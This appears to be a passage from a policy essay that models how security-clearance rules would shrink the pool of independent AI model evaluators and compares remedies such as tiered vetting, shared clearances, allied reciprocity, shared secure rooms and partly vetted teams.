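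The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 percent of workers start work on a preliminary decision, before the final one. The preliminary decision is based on a clean form, fingerprints and the most useful record checks. Only about half of agencies had supplied data for the estimate, and the council cannot fully audit it. By the end of fiscal year 2028, officials want preliminary decisions to take 25 days for moderate-risk cases, which include Secret clearances, and 45 days for most high-risk cases.

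Britain's system would exclude a different group, recent arrivals. Its checks depend more on how long an applicant has lived in the country than on her nationality, and recruiters usually expect five years' residence for Security Check. A Canadian researcher who moved to London two years ago might have to wait three more years before applying. If she had moved to San Francisco instead, she could not get a full US clearance without becoming a citizen, even after ten years there. Foreign nationals can get only a limited authorisation, and rarely do. Developed Vetting can also be slow, as it was at Huawei's centre.

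### What happens to 100 evaluators

The calculation below starts with 100 qualified people who work in the United States. In the strict version, each needs a Secret clearance. In the lenient version, they go through an investigation like the one for the Pentagon's cybersecurity assessors, with an equivalent check for foreigners, and may start work after a preliminary decision. The waiting times are the current average for contractors and the government's target for moderate-risk cases. All the percentages are assumptions, because nobody has published the real rates for AI evaluators.

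| Step | Strict version | People left | Lenient version | People left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | | 100 | | 100 |
| Eligible | 55% are US citizens | 55 | 95% have a past that investigators can check | 95 |
| Willing to apply | 70% | 39 | 90% | 86 |
| Approved | 90% | 35 | 97% | 83 |
| Years of work available in the first year | After a 197-day wait | 16 | After a 25-day wait | 77 |

Under the strict rule, 35 of the 100 evaluators remain, one too few to give each of the six companies a team. In the first year, those 35 could do only as much work as 16 full-time staff, because they would spend more than half the year waiting. The lenient rule leaves enough evaluators for two teams at each company, with 11 to spare.

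The result depends mostly on the first two percentages. If 75 percent of the evaluators were citizens, 47 would remain under the strict rule; if 40 percent were, 25 would remain. An easier standard of approval would do little for the pool, since approving every citizen who applied would add only four people to the original 35. Admitting foreign nationals could nearly double the pool.

Waiting time is a temporary loss, at least for people who stay in the field. From the second year, the 35 evaluators could work full time. A preliminary decision after 25 days would also double the strict version's first-year output, from about 16 years of work to 32.

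Growth in the field would make up for the strict rule only slowly. If the number of qualified people rose by half every year and the percentages stayed the same, the number of cleared evaluators would pass 100 in the third year. But by then nearly 340 people would be qualified, and developers would probably have more models for them to examine.

### Who else would be lost

Many academics would drop out at the second step. NPR quotes Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluations, as saying that academics can be evaluators without working for an evaluation organisation. But doctoral students need publishable results for their theses, and young professors need them for promotion. They have good reason to turn down a classified test that takes a year and leaves them with nothing to show a hiring committee.

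Critics of the government might stay away too. Criticism of AI policy should not count against applicants, but they may still doubt that officials would treat them fairly. In April the White House removed a new director of the US testing center, partly out of hostility to his former employer, Anthropic. Applicants would also have to give the government a detailed account of their lives, and some people who distrust the government will refuse on principle.

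Former employees who fell out with a developer are a harder case. OpenAI said three safety employees it dismissed had broken its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to CNBC. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

An investigator who checked either man's employment record would find a dismissal for mishandling secrets, the kind of conduct vetting exists to detect. A developer should hesitate to let him into its systems if OpenAI's account is right. But if his own account is right, vetting would punish him for helping evaluators and exclude someone who knows from the inside how a developer's safeguards work. Vetting officers would need to hear both sides, and should not refuse someone on a former employer's word alone.

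Vetting would discourage part-time specialists. A virologist might spend two weeks a year judging whether a model's answers about pathogens are correct. Few people would fill in a long questionnaire and wait more than six months for two weeks' work, especially if they already had a full-time job.

Conflict-of-interest rules shrink the pool further. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety consultant who has worked on nuclear systems and government AI evaluations, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably crossed paths with the AI companies in their careers. METR has disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI developers' staff, and that some people on one of its assessments had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing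 Anthropic if it had to meet the legal standard for accountants.

That standard may be too strict for such a young field, but even a milder one would shrink the pool. If half of the 35 cleared evaluators had a disqualifying tie to a particular developer, that developer would have only 17 or 18 to choose from. The two rules may also work against each other. People who already hold clearances often come from defence work and may know little about training AI models, while those who know the most often learned it at a developer.

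Strict vetting would probably favour large consulting firms, which can absorb the delay because they have thousands of employees. Some already have classified contracts. But they also have more commercial interests. Accenture, for example, promotes the business use of Anthropic's AI tools while its evaluators assess Anthropic's models. A rule meant to protect secrets could replace small nonprofits that refuse developers' money with firms that depend on it.

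### Matching the check to the access

The simplest remedy is to vet evaluators less strictly when they have less access. Someone who queries a model through the developer's interface might need only proof of identity and a conflict-of-interest declaration. An on-site evaluator could undergo a lenient check, and the developer could reserve a strict one for those with access to the weights.

On the assumptions above, this would keep all 83 people from the lenient version in work, and 35 of them could also fill the strict posts. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors' skills in a similar way, with tiered certificates and endorsements for particular specialities. It would be sensible to record clearance and skill accreditation separately, since a trustworthy evaluator may not be competent.

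The weakness of having different levels of vetting is that someone has to decide which level each task requires. A developer that wanted to keep inquisitive people away from its training records could claim that they are as sensitive as its weights. The state, or the body that accredits auditors, could prevent this by publishing a list of materials and the vetting each requires. A developer would then have to justify any exception in writing.

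### One check for several developers

An evaluator who works at three developers could go through three separate checks. If each took 25 days and she had to do them in sequence, she would lose 75 days. With a shared status, she would need one check and then a short transfer to each new developer. The federal government already does something similar. The Performance Accountability Council reports that the Defense Department takes up to two days to accept a person it has already vetted at the same or a higher level. At that speed, she would lose 29 days instead of 75.

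Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to set up an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the nonprofit board that oversees auditors of US public companies. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could also run a shared check, or a state could attach the result to a register like California's. Either should inspire more trust than a list developers keep themselves.

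Shared vetting also makes mistakes more serious. If one developer wrongly rejects an evaluator, she can work for another, but a wrong rejection by a shared body could end her career in the field, which makes a right of appeal more important. A wrong approval would give a thief access to the systems of every developer that relied on it.

The body would have to act quickly when a later record check raised a concern. About 984,000 contractor staff are under the US government's continuous vetting. ClearanceJobs reports that an unresolved alert can stop one of them from moving to a new contract, and that employers have no reliable timetable for settling it. An evaluator with 14 days' notice of a test could miss it because of an open question about an old debt, just as if she had been refused. A fixed deadline, after which she keeps her status unless the body finds a specific danger, would protect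 her from such delays.

### Help from allied governments

Apollo's London staff could go through British vetting, and the United States could accept the result. This would avoid a second investigation of people whose records are mostly in Britain, where American investigators would have more trouble checking them.

The gain would be modest. Suppose ten of the 45 foreigners in the strict version came from close allies that could vet them. If they applied and passed at the same rates as the Americans, the pool would grow by six, from 35 to 41. Researchers from China, India and most other countries would still be excluded, however long they had lived in the United States.

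American policy might not allow even this much. The June order that cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models made no exception for allies. An agreement between governments would have to cover export controls as well as clearances, or an evaluator could pass vetting and still be barred from using the model.

### Rooms that many firms could use

A small evaluator would struggle to pay for its own secure room. AVERI's goal of $13 million for 14 people over two years is about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, a $2 million room, a figure chosen only for illustration, would cost as much as employing one person for more than four years. Ten organisations sharing the room would pay $200,000 each.

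A neutral operator, such as a federally funded research center, could run the room and rent it out by the week. It would have to keep the users apart, since one might be testing OpenAI's model and the next Google's. When the Air Force's nuclear verifiers share a laboratory with a developer, the two are never allowed in at the same time, and the same rule would work here. METR now works in a building it shares with some AI developers' staff, which would not be suitable for a developer's most sensitive material.

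Shared rooms would be most useful for classified tests, where the model has to run on government-approved computers anyway. They would help less with embedded evaluation, because developers generally want outsiders to read training code and internal records on the developer's own premises. Shared rooms also would not speed up security clearances.

### Teams in which only some members are vetted

A clean team, like those companies use in mergers, could also reduce vetting, because only the people who read the most sensitive records would need the strict check. In a team of six, that might be two people. The other four could design tests, analyse less sensitive results and write the report.

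Two vetted evaluators are better than one, because a single evaluator could misread a record, or keep quiet about it, and none of her colleagues could check. Even with two, the rest of the team would have to rely on the pair's summary, and a specialist who never saw the training code might not know which question to ask about it. The pair should therefore include the team's best technical investigators, not simply those with the cleanest backgrounds.

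With mixed teams, one team at each of the six companies would need 12 people with the strict check and 24 with the lenient one, well within the available 35 and 83. Three teams at each company would need 36 and 72. The strict posts would be only one person short, but the total of 108 would exceed the whole vetted pool of 83.

At that point, even abolishing vetting would not fill the teams, because the original pool had only 100 people. The field would have to train more evaluators, which Irwin reports may take longer than many people realise. Representative Sara Jacobs told Irwin that the federal bill she is working on would have the government do some of the evaluation while independent organisations grow. Government evaluators could take on the classified tests first, since those are the hardest for outsiders to staff.
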